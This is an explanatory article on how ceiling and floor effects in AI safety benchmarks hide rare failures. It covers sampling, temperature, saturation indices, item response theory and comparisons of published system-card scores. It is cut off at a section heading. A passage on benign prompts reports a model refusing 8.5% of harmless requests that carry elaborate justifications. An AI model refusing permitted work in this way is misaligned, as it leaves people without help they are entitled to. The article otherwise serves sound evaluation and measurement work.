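# Ceiling and Floor Effects in AI Safety Scores: Finding and Measuring the Rare Failures They Hide

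## What a safety score measures and where it runs out of room

A safety score for an AI model is a percentage that summarises how often the model behaves acceptably on a set of test requests. Developers publish these scores in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, and outside organisations publish them in benchmarks. As models improve, their scores cluster near the limits of the scale, 100% for refusing harmful requests and 0% for giving harmful answers, which makes differences between models hard to see. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect at the top of a scale and a floor effect at the bottom. Two models can both score above 99% while one fails ten times as often as the other, a large practical difference for a service that handles millions of requests a day.

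### From prompts to a percentage

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports a typical safety score. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.1 requests that violated the company's usage policy and assessed one response to each. The model's headline score, its overall "harmless response rate", was 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points.

To produce a safety score, testers assemble a set of prompts and collect the model's answers. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, labels each answer as a failure or not, depending on whether it breaks the safety criterion in use. The testers then average the labels. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the same procedure on a larger scale in its AILuminate benchmark. The official test has 12,000 private prompts per language across 12 hazard categories, and a tuned ensemble of evaluator models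 judges the answers.

Every step involves choices that can change the final score. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the response as a function of the prompt and the system's configuration (its standing instructions, the maximum length of an answer, and the settings that govern how it picks its words). They also distinguish the judge from the criterion it is supposed to apply, because judges make mistakes, and they treat the observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. This last point is easy to forget, so it helps to write the probability down.

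Let x be a prompt and y a possible answer, and let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x under the chosen settings. Let J(x, y) equal 1 if the judge labels the answer a failure and 0 if not. The per-prompt failure probability is then

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) · J(x, y), summed over all possible answers y.

This is the chance that one sampled answer to one fixed prompt is a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the same quantity and call it "query-risk". For a test with n prompts, the mean failure rate is the plain average:

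μ = [p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)] / n.

A tester can't observe p(x) or μ directly. Drawing one answer per prompt gives n zeros and ones, whose average estimates μ. The headline score is 100% minus that estimate. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but a single zero or one is a very crude estimate of p(x) for an individual prompt. A prompt with a 1% failure probability gives a clean answer 99 times out of 100, and each clean answer is recorded as a zero, just as it would be for a prompt on which the model never fails.

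Many tests instead report a refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. If the model ought to decline every prompt in the set, and the judge counts anything other than a refusal as a failure, then a refusal rate of 99.9% is equivalent to a failure rate of 0.1%, and the ceiling of one scale is the floor of the other. Otherwise, the two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a dangerous question harmlessly or refuse an innocent one. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts, which is a good reason to also report over-refusal on benign requests, as Anthropic did for Opus 5 in July 2026.

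### Ceilings and floors

Psychologists encountered this problem long before anyone tested a chatbot. Doctors screen for dementia with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test with a maximum of 30 points. It works because most healthy people find its questions easy. But Green, Shafto and colleagues (2015) point out in *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* that when healthy people take the test, high-functioning participants may all score near 30, so the spread of their scores no longer reflects the spread of their abilities. To tell them apart, the test would need a wider range of questions.

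*Cognitive function in generally healthy adults age 70 years and older* gives a picture of the effect. Among 2,151 healthy older adults in five European countries, the median MMSE score was 29 out of 30, and the middle half of the group scored between 28 and 30. When the researchers split the participants by sex, age and education, the median stayed at 29 in every subgroup except the older participants with less schooling, who had 28. The same people also took a harder test, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which likewise has a maximum of 30. There the median was 26, and the subgroup medians ran from 24 to 27. Differences between groups that hardly show on the easy test are plain on the harder one. (The trial admitted only people with at least 24 points on the MMSE. That trims the bottom of the distribution, but it does not account for the crowding at the top.)

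A ceiling can also hide change. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of memory research, warns that if healthy participants reach the maximum score soon after learning the material, a study may underestimate how much they later forget. Someone who remembers more than the test can measure can forget some of it before their score drops. The review adds that ceiling and floor effects both reduce the measured variance below its true level, which makes comparisons between groups less sensitive.

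All of this also applies to a refusal rate near 100%, but a safety test can run out of room for two separate reasons. The prompts may be too easy, like the questions in the MMSE. Any recent model refuses a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, for example. Or the test may be too coarse. With 1,000 prompts and one answer to each, the score moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so no result between 99.9% and 100% is possible. A model that fails with probability 0.01% on every prompt will get a perfect score in about 90% of runs. A model with ten times that failure probability will get one in about 37% of runs, so the two will often tie at 100%.

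Collecting more answers lets a coarse test detect smaller differences. It helps much less when the prompts are too easy, because the test still measures only how a model handles blunt requests. Benchmark researchers call a test saturated when the best models score near the highest level observed and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Too few answers or overly easy prompts can each cause this.

A grading scheme can impose a similar limit. The highest of AILuminate's five grades, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses violate the standard. On 12,000 prompts with one response each, that means fewer than 12 violations, so a system with 11 violations gets the same grade as a system with none.

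### One gap on three scales

If Model A scores 99.9% on a safety test and Model B scores 99.99%, their scores differ by only 0.09 percentage points. But over a million requests comparable to those in the test, Model A will produce about 1,000 failures and Model B about 100.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Gap | Use it to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in per cent | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09 points | how many failures a switch from A to B would prevent, given the number of requests |
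| Failure rate | 0.1% | 0.01% | a factor of 10 | how many times as often A fails |
| Logarithmic ("nines") | 3 | 4 | 1 nine | how models compare when their rates span several powers of ten |

The percentage-point gap is more useful than it looks. Over a million requests, a gap of 0.09 points means 900 fewer failures, and someone deciding whether a safer model is worth its extra cost needs that number. But the gap is a poor measure of how different the two models are.

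The ratio of failure rates does that well. MLCommons bases most of its AILuminate grades on such ratios, comparing each system with a "reference model". MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines this as a composite of the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system with more than three times as many violating responses as the reference gets "Poor", and one with less than half as many gets "Very Good". But a ratio doesn't show how large the failure rates are, and a tenfold increase in a one-in-a-billion risk may not be worth attention.

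The logarithmic scale comes from reliability engineering, where engineers count the nines in a figure like 99.99%. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so 99.95% is about 3.3 nines. Each additional nine means a tenfold cut in failures, and models that overlap on a percentage chart spread out evenly on this scale. But equal steps on the scale don't represent equal amounts of harm. Improving from 90% to 99% prevents 90,000 failures per million requests, while improving from 99.99% to 99.999% prevents 90. A test with zero observed failures also can't be plotted directly, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the tester has to plot an upper bound on the failure rate instead.

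The figures of 1,000 and 100 hold only for comparable requests, and real traffic seldom looks like a collection of harmful prompts. They are also averages. Angell and colleagues mention a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. This model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but if the queries are independent, the chance of at least one on any particular day is only about 63%.

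### Three tails that an average can hide

A mean failure rate, even a perfectly accurate one, doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. Two models could both have μ = 0.1% on a test with 1,000 prompts and still pose very different risks. Suppose one fails with probability 0.1% on every prompt, while the other always fails on one prompt and never fails on the other 999. Anyone who finds that one prompt can make the second model fail at will and can pass the prompt on to others. The first model has no such prompt, but a user who sends it any one of the prompts 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

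A rare failure can come from a rare prompt or from a rare output to an ordinary prompt. Angell and colleagues describe these as two axes of safety evaluation, the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs. To find rare bad prompts, a tester needs more prompts or more cleverly designed ones, because repeating the existing set will never turn up a prompt that is missing from it. To find rare outputs, the tester has to give the model the same prompt many times.

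The remaining tail is severity. A judge that returns 0 or 1 gives a crude insult the same weight as working instructions for a weapon. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of each kind of harm by its severity and add up the products. By that measure, a model with ten failures per million can be more dangerous than one with a hundred if one of the ten is catastrophic. Hendrycks (2024) says in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* that competent risk management has to consider low-probability, high-impact events. The term "tail risk" covers risk from rare prompts, rare outputs, and rare but severe harms, all of which barely affect an average.

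### Temperature, greedy decoding and naive sampling

A language model can produce rare outputs because it writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and, at each step, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) represents this as a tree in which every node has one branch for each token in the vocabulary and the leaves are the complete answers. The per-prompt failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful leaves. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) similarly defines harm as the total probability of harmful continuations up to a fixed length, and notes that computing it over the entire distribution is intractable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible 100-token answers.

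A setting called temperature, T, controls how randomly the model picks from these probabilities. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Suppose that a model's reply to a harmful prompt depends on its first token, with a 99% chance of a token that opens a refusal and a 1% chance of one that opens a compliant answer. At T = 0.5 the odds against compliance are 9,801 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, so the chance of compliance falls to about 0.01%. At T = 2 it rises to about 9%. Real answers involve hundreds of such steps, and a model that starts to comply can still refuse partway through, but the example shows why a failure probability means little without the temperature used. *Evaluating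 Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure probabilities separately for each temperature.

Greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero. The model always takes its most probable next token, so each prompt should have one fixed answer, although small numerical differences between runs can change it. Testers like greedy decoding because its results are easy to reproduce. It is close to useless for measuring rare outputs, because p(x) can only be 0 or 1. In the example above, p(x) is 0 regardless of how the model behaves at the temperature users get.

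The obvious way to estimate p(x) at a realistic temperature is naive sampling, also known as direct Monte Carlo. The tester draws k ordinary answers to the prompt, has the judge label them, and divides the number of failures by k. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and with a reliable judge the estimate is correct on average. However, it needs many answers when failures are rare. Precision for a small probability is usually measured by the relative error, which is the standard error of the estimate divided by the true value. For naive sampling and small p, this is roughly 1/√(kp), where kp is the expected number of failures in the sample. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which means sampling about 10,000 answers to a single prompt if the model fails once in a hundred answers, or 100 million if it fails once in a million.

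## Checking whether a safety benchmark is saturated

Before paying for thousands of answers to each prompt, a tester should check whether the test can still separate the models. If nearly every model passes nearly every prompt, the money may be better spent on new prompts. The published scores and the number of prompts are enough to compare the spread of the best scores with their uncertainty. If a tester also has a record of which model passed which prompt, they can count the prompts that nearly every model passes and check whether the score measures a single attribute.

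### The spread of scores at the top

Suppose two models score 99.9% and 99.5% on a safety test with 1,000 prompts and one answer to each. The standard error of a score s on n prompts is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). For the difference between two independent scores, the tester squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. Here that gives 0.24 percentage points, so the gap of 0.4 points is about 1.6 standard errors wide. The usual convention asks for 1.96. By that convention the test has not separated the models, even though one of them failed five times as often as the other. With the same scores on 10,000 prompts, the gap would be 5.2 standard errors wide and nobody would doubt it. (With one failure against five, the approximation is poor anyway, and a later section covers intervals that suit such small counts.)

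Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this comparison into a saturation index. They take the five best models on a benchmark, subtract the fifth-best score from the best, and divide by the standard error of the difference:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

The index is then

S = exp(−R²).

If the five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error between first and fifth place gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when the index is 0.7 or above and "very high" when it is 0.9 or above. To reach 0.7, the gap has to be smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

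The index calculates the standard error with √n where the textbook formula has n, so it treats a benchmark with 10,000 prompts as if it had 100. This matters a great deal for safety tests. Akhtar and colleagues used √n because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size. In their worked example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With √n, this one-point gap is 0.30 standard errors and the index is 0.92, which is very high. With n, the gap is 1.4 standard errors and the index falls to about 0.14, which counts as low.

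Suppose the best model on a 10,000-prompt safety test scores 99.9% and the fifth-best scores 99.5%. They fail 10 and 50 prompts respectively, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce, yet the index is still 0.77, or "high" saturation. Anyone applying the index to a large safety test should therefore use the ordinary standard error, or at least calculate the index both ways. When Akhtar and colleagues did this for their own collection, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The index is a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how close their top scores are, but its labels are much less reliable.

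A benchmark is saturated only if the top models' scores are both close together and near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but well below any ceiling. In their example, LiveBench, a regularly refreshed set of questions, the top five models scored within about one point of each other at around 79%, and the benchmark's index was 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500. Scores might stagnate because current models share a weakness that a later generation will overcome, or because the benchmark's answer key contains errors that no model can match.

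The formula can't tell these cases apart, because it contains only the gap and the standard error. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. The tester also has to look at the scores themselves. If five models all score about 80% on a set of harmful requests, the sensible next step is to read the failures they share, which may be prompts that the judge mislabels. If they all score 99.9%, there are few failures to read.

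Akhtar and colleagues computed the index for 60 text benchmarks, drawn largely from model developers' reports. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Age seemed to matter, with 42.9% of the benchmarks from the previous two years saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend on its own was not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

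Two popular remedies, open-ended answers and private test questions, did not seem to help. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though the evidence on private benchmarks is weak because there were only four among the 60. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. It is unclear how far these findings apply to safety benchmarks, because few of the 60 are safety tests (one is AIR-Bench, which takes its risk categories from regulations and company policies) and because developers train their models specifically to refuse the kinds of request that safety tests contain.

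Saturation can be good news, because if every model passes a valid test, the models have learned what it measures. A saturated test of blunt harmful requests can't rank the best models, but it can still serve as an alarm. A sudden drop to 95% would be a clear sign that something had gone wrong in training.

### Prompts that nearly every model passes

An item is a single question or prompt in a test. An item that every model passes adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot affect the ranking. If every model passes 950 of a test's 1,000 items, all the differences between models come from the other 50. Two models with overall scores of 98% and 99% have passed 60% and 80% of those 50 items, a gap of 20 percentage points instead of one. But that gap is measured on only 50 items, so it is as uncertain as a result from a 50-item test.

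In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked HELM Safety, a public suite of five safety datasets hosted at Stanford, for saturation. They used the item-by-item results of 81 models on the four datasets that consist of harmful requests. Two language models had judged each answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both judges had given it the top mark. Even under this strict rule, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest. Almost every model passed almost every item on these three datasets, so the researchers set them aside as saturated. On the remaining dataset, HarmBench, the average pass rate was 0.67.

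These averages cover the whole pool, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to GPT-5.1, so they are only indirect evidence about the best models. On HarmBench, the 21 OpenAI models averaged 0.866 and the 11 Anthropic models 0.889, while the open-weight models averaged 0.507, so much of the spread comes from models that few people would now shortlist. Someone choosing between current frontier models should repeat the count with only those models.

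Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around school and university exams, shows how little the easy items contribute. It assigns each test-taker an ability θ. For harmful requests, the test-takers are AI models and θ would be something like the tendency to refuse. Each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a test-taker passes an item is

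P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

If ability (θ) equals difficulty (b), the chance of passing (P) is 50%. As θ rises, P follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and a sets how steep the curve is. Statisticians can't observe θ, a or b directly, so they estimate all three together from the table of passes and failures, choosing the values that make that table most probable.

The curve flattens near the top. On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with θ = 4.6 passes 99% of the time, and a model with θ = 6.9 passes 99.9% of the time. That difference of 2.3 units of ability raises the pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points. In the middle of the curve, the same difference raises it by 41 points, from 50% to 91%.

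The information in an item measures how precisely one response to it pins down θ. It depends on how fast P changes with θ and on how noisy a single response is. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a response that is either a pass or a failure is P(1 − P). Fisher information, the standard measure, is the squared slope divided by the variance:

I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P).

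An item that a model passes half the time provides information equal to 0.25a². If a is the same, an item that it passes 99% of the time provides about 1/25 as much (0.0099a²), and one that it passes 99.9% of the time provides about 1/250 as much. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A thousand prompts that a model passes 99.9% of the time therefore give about as precise an estimate of its ability as four prompts that it passes half the time.

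A large, easy test can still distinguish models that differ greatly. The earlier models at 99% and 99.9% have a tenfold difference in failures, and on 10,000 easy prompts the gap between their estimated abilities would be about seven standard errors, which is ample. But 50 harder prompts, which the weaker model passes half the time, would give a gap of about four standard errors. An easy test needs a great many prompts to detect even a large difference, and it will usually miss a small one.

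The calculation with 50 hard prompts assumes that the same ability determines how a model answers both hard and easy prompts. If refusing a blunt request and refusing a disguised one are separate skills, we can't learn much about one by measuring the other precisely.

### Whether one score stands for one attribute

Two models can both score 90% because they are equally inclined to refuse harmful requests, or because one is weak on hacking and the other on copyright. Stewart and colleagues tested whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. It was the only dataset in their selection with enough variation to analyse.

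HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. After processing, the researchers had 398 items: 199 direct, 99 contextual and 100 on copyright. If one tendency drives all the responses, a statistical model with a single θ for each AI model should predict them about as well as one with several. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted various statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different random splits.

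They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the statistical model assigned to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. Always predicting a 50% chance of a pass scores 0.693, and always predicting 67%, the dataset average, scores about 0.63.

| Statistical model | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter model | 1 | 0.470 |
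| Rasch model (the same a for every item) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter model (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter model, by type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter model, by harm topic | 7 | 0.255 |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case against a single dimension. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so a well-fitted two-parameter model should match its training data at least as closely as the Rasch model does. Here it does much worse on both the hidden responses and the training responses, where the audit's fit statistics imply an average log-loss of about 0.47, against 0.31 for the Rasch model. This suggests a problem with the fitting procedure, so the fair comparison for 0.258 is the best one-dimensional model's 0.322.

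The three-dimensional model still predicts clearly better on that comparison. Its advantage of 0.064 hardly varied between the five splits, and it raises the typical probability assigned to the correct outcome from about 72% to 77%. Greater flexibility does not explain the advantage, because the model has fewer fitted quantities than its rival (1,039 against 1,275). The seven-dimensional model is barely better than the three-dimensional one, and the researchers do not claim to know the true number of dimensions.

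Much of the improvement seems to come from copyright. The estimated abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. When they removed the copyright items and repeated the test, the two-dimensional model's advantage over the one-dimensional model was only 0.278 to 0.293. It did better in all five splits, so there is probably some real difference between direct and contextual requests, but the difference is small enough that a single score for both would not be very misleading. Including copyright, which makes up a quarter of the items, in that score is harder to justify.

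The researchers also looked for items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal overall ability had different chances of passing. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and exam boards test for it to find questions that are unfair to one group of pupils. When models were matched on overall HarmBench ability, 13 of the 398 items showed a difference. When they were matched separately within each type of request, only one did. An apparent quirk of one developer's models on a particular prompt may thus come from averaging different kinds of request together. But the matching uses the same items it is supposed to test, so it can also hide real differences between the developers, as Stewart and colleagues point out.

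These findings come from 81 models that happened to be on a leaderboard. Models from the same developer share training methods and data, so the 81 provide less independent evidence than unrelated models would. The newest model dates from November 2025, and current models could give different results. The results also depend on HELM's two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, because the researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier. Still, a tester can act on the main finding with little extra work by publishing separate scores for direct requests, contextual requests and copyright alongside the average.

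### What developers report

System cards generally report aggregate rates, not which model passed which prompt, so readers can usually check only the spread of scores. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) itself describes the company's standard test of disallowed content as "relatively saturated" and no longer a useful signal of incremental change. OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing the results and move to a harder set of multi-turn conversations.

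The same card shows how easy it is to miss large differences in failure rates near the ceiling. On a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking as generally "on par" with its predecessor o3. For prompts about violence, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.999 and o3 scored 0.992, so o3's failure rate was eight times as high. In the other three categories it was roughly two to five times as high. OpenAI printed no margins of error beside these scores, and the differences may be partly noise. Both scores are also rounded. A score printed as 0.999 could be anything from 0.9985 to 0.9995, and with similar rounding in o3's score, the ratio of eight could be anywhere from 5 to 17. Scores this close to the limit need at least one more decimal place, or preferably the raw counts.

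Anthropic publishes more detail. On its single-turn tests, which assess one answer to one message, the harmless response rate rose from 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99.78% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is a rise of about one percentage point, while the failure rate fell from 1.24% to 0.22%, a factor of 5.6. But the test changed in between. The Opus 4.1 figure, from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), covered only English prompts, whereas the Opus 4.5 figure combined six languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 also reports results for Opus 4.1 on the newer test.

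| Comparison | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own card (English; six languages) | 98.76% | 99.78% | 5.6 |
| Same test, six languages | 99.14% | 99.78% | 3.9 |
| Same test, English only | 98.76% | 99.59% | 3.0 |

The like-for-like ratio is therefore between three and four. On the six-language test, the margins were ±0.05 points for Opus 4.1 and ±0.03 for Opus 4.5. Even at the extremes of both margins, the ratio stays between about 3.2 and 4.8, so the improvement is real. Anthropic nevertheless described its single-turn tests as "nearing saturation". The scores were close to the ceiling, but the test had enough answers to distinguish these two models easily. It therefore met Akhtar and colleagues' condition that scores be near the ceiling but, at least for this pair, not their condition that scores be statistically indistinguishable.

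By the next Opus release, the top two models had become hard to separate. Opus 4.6 scored 99.64% and Opus 4.5 scored 99.69%, a gap of 0.05 points, about the same size as the margins of error. Anthropic called the single-turn tests saturated but kept them to catch regressions. It had also added Hindi and a category on high-yield explosives, which changed the scores of older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.87% in the previous card to 97.95% in the new one, so its failure rate nearly doubled because the test changed. Anyone who compares models across cards can easily mistake a change in the test for a change in safety.

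A benchmark can separate two models statistically without showing a difference that matters. Anthropic wrote an experimental set of 140,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign. On the harmful half, Opus 4.5 scored 99.28% and Opus 4.6 scored 99.18%. The difference was statistically significant, as even small differences tend to be with so many prompts, but Anthropic's staff read the answers and found no meaningful difference in safety.

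The benign prompts, which test over-refusal, produced a much more surprising result. The old test had a floor effect because both models scored close to the ideal refusal rate of 0%. On its English prompts, Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.37%, which made Sonnet 4.5 look slightly better. On the new prompts, which surround harmless questions with elaborate justifications, the ranking reversed and the gap widened, with Sonnet 4.5 refusing 8.50% and Opus 4.6 refusing 0.04%. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long justification as a sign of bad intent, which the old test missed because its simpler prompts didn't contain one.

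More recent rates are further below the ceiling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% of harmful requests, Fable 5 to 96.94% and Opus 4.8 to 97.46%. The margins of error were about 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the test clearly separates Opus 5 from Opus 4.8. Anthropic had updated the prompts again, so comparing these figures with those from 2025 can't show that models have become less safe. Comparisons within the card are still fair, and Anthropic traced Opus 5's lower rate mainly to answers on illegal drugs and disordered eating that contained too much practical detail. In September, Anthropic reported that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to such requests somewhat more often than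 its other recent models did.

The order of the models also depends on the setting. Sonnet 5 scored below Opus 4.8 without a system prompt, but it came first in the claude.ai app, where a system prompt applies, with 99.20%. Its failure rate in the app was about a quarter of its rate without a system prompt. An average of 96% can also hide areas where models still score at the ceiling. Opus 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 all scored 100% on single-turn requests about child safety without a system prompt, but in longer conversations on the subject they behaved appropriately only 86% to 89% of the time.

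## Choosing a harder or better-weighted test

If a safety test is saturated because its prompts are too easy, testers can write harder ones. They can also add harmless prompts, to see how often a model with a high refusal rate refuses those too, or weight failures by how common or serious they are in the real world. Each of these changes what the score measures, so testers can't compare a model's new score with its old one, and each introduces new sources of error.

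### Prompts on which earlier models failed

After retiring its saturated standard test, OpenAI moved to the Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations from real use that concentrates on cases its existing models were not yet handling well. The score is the share of responses without content that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives scores for the three models in the GPT-5.6 family (Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna) and for their predecessor.

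| Category | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| Gore | 0.800 | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Sexual content | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.944 |
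| Sexual content involving minors | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

Most of these scores leave room for improvement, but the categories seem to be small. Every extremism score in the table and in OpenAI's August update is a multiple of 1/53 to three decimal places, which suggests that the category contains 53 conversations. A single failure would then move the score by almost two percentage points. The gore scores fit 65 conversations in the same way. With that many conversations, Sol's fall on gore from 0.800 to 0.708 would be only about 1.2 standard errors, while Luna's fall to 0.585 would be about 2.7. OpenAI has made the prompts harder, but each category still seems too small to detect rare failures.

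OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Sol failed on 5.2% of the benchmark's sexual-content conversations. Before release, OpenAI also had Sol answer a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, a method described in a later section. About 0.07% of those turns were automatically labeled as containing forbidden sexual content, roughly a seventieth of the benchmark rate. Most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with sex, and the benchmark contains the hardest of those that do.

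Choosing prompts because a model failed them can also make a test unfair to that model. Suppose Models A and B each fail 10 of 1,000 prompts, and two of those prompts are the same for both. Each model fails its own 10 every time, so the two are equally safe on the full set. On a hard test built from A's 10 failures, A will score 0% and B will score 80%. A test built from B's failures would reverse the result. In practice the effect is weaker, because A failed some of the prompts by chance and will pass them the next time, but the test still favours whichever model the tester did not use to pick the prompts, which is often the newest one.

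OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains an extreme case. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of them and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected, given how it obtained the prompts. The 91.5-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much more robust Astra is, though Astra may well be far more robust. To guard against the separate problem of training on the test, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. On the Production Benchmarks and its other safety tests, where the selection was less severe, OpenAI reports only that Astra did as well as Sol or better.

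A fairer hard test would draw on the failures of several developers' models, or on the failures of models outside the comparison.

### Standard and adversarial scores compared

Harder prompts are only worth the trouble if they separate models that looked alike before. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tested five language models on standard safety benchmarks and again under established jailbreaks. These are the shares of safe responses to text prompts:

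| Model | Standard | Adversarial | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59% | 54.26% | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% | 41.17% | 46.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09% | 31.43% | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19% | 33.42% | 46.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60% | 46.39% | 20.2 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were 3.5 points apart on the standard tests and 13.1 points apart on the adversarial ones. The adversarial prompts made the underlying difference easier to see but not much larger. Much of the widening comes from the scale, because the same difference in ability produces a bigger gap near 50% than near 90%. If the two models' log-odds of a safe response had stayed as far apart as on the standard tests, the adversarial gap would still have been about 10 points. The ratio of their failure rates fell from 1.42 to 1.29.

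Doubao 1.8 and Qwen3-VL stayed about two points apart and swapped places. More surprisingly, Grok 4.1 Fast came last by a wide margin on the standard tests but second on the adversarial ones. The two kinds of test evidently measure somewhat different things, so a tester can't treat the adversarial score as a magnified version of the standard one. Part of the explanation may be that the standard average includes a multiple-choice test of social bias, on which scores ranged from 45% to 99%. That range is enough to shift an average of five tests by almost 11 points.

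Ma and colleagues also created a fairness problem like the one described above by using a Qwen model to remove the easy prompts from three of the five standard sets before sampling 100 from each. Prompts that the Qwen model handled well were more likely to be removed, which probably lowered Qwen3-VL's score.

An adversarial test can be easier for a model than a standard one. When the prompts combined text with images, GPT-5.2 scored 92.14% on the standard tests and 97.24% on the adversarial ones, so the adversarial tests left less room to measure improvement. The text results don't directly show how models that score above 99% on standard tests would do on adversarial ones, because the best score on the standard text tests was below 92%. They only make it plausible that adversarial tests would reveal differences between such models.

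How much adversarial scores should count depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of the July system card, the blogger thezvi argues that it matters little if a determined user can extract hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice. That seems right for hateful statements, but it is a poor guide for help with weapons, where a single success by the wrong person could be catastrophic.

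### Harmless prompts and Youden's J

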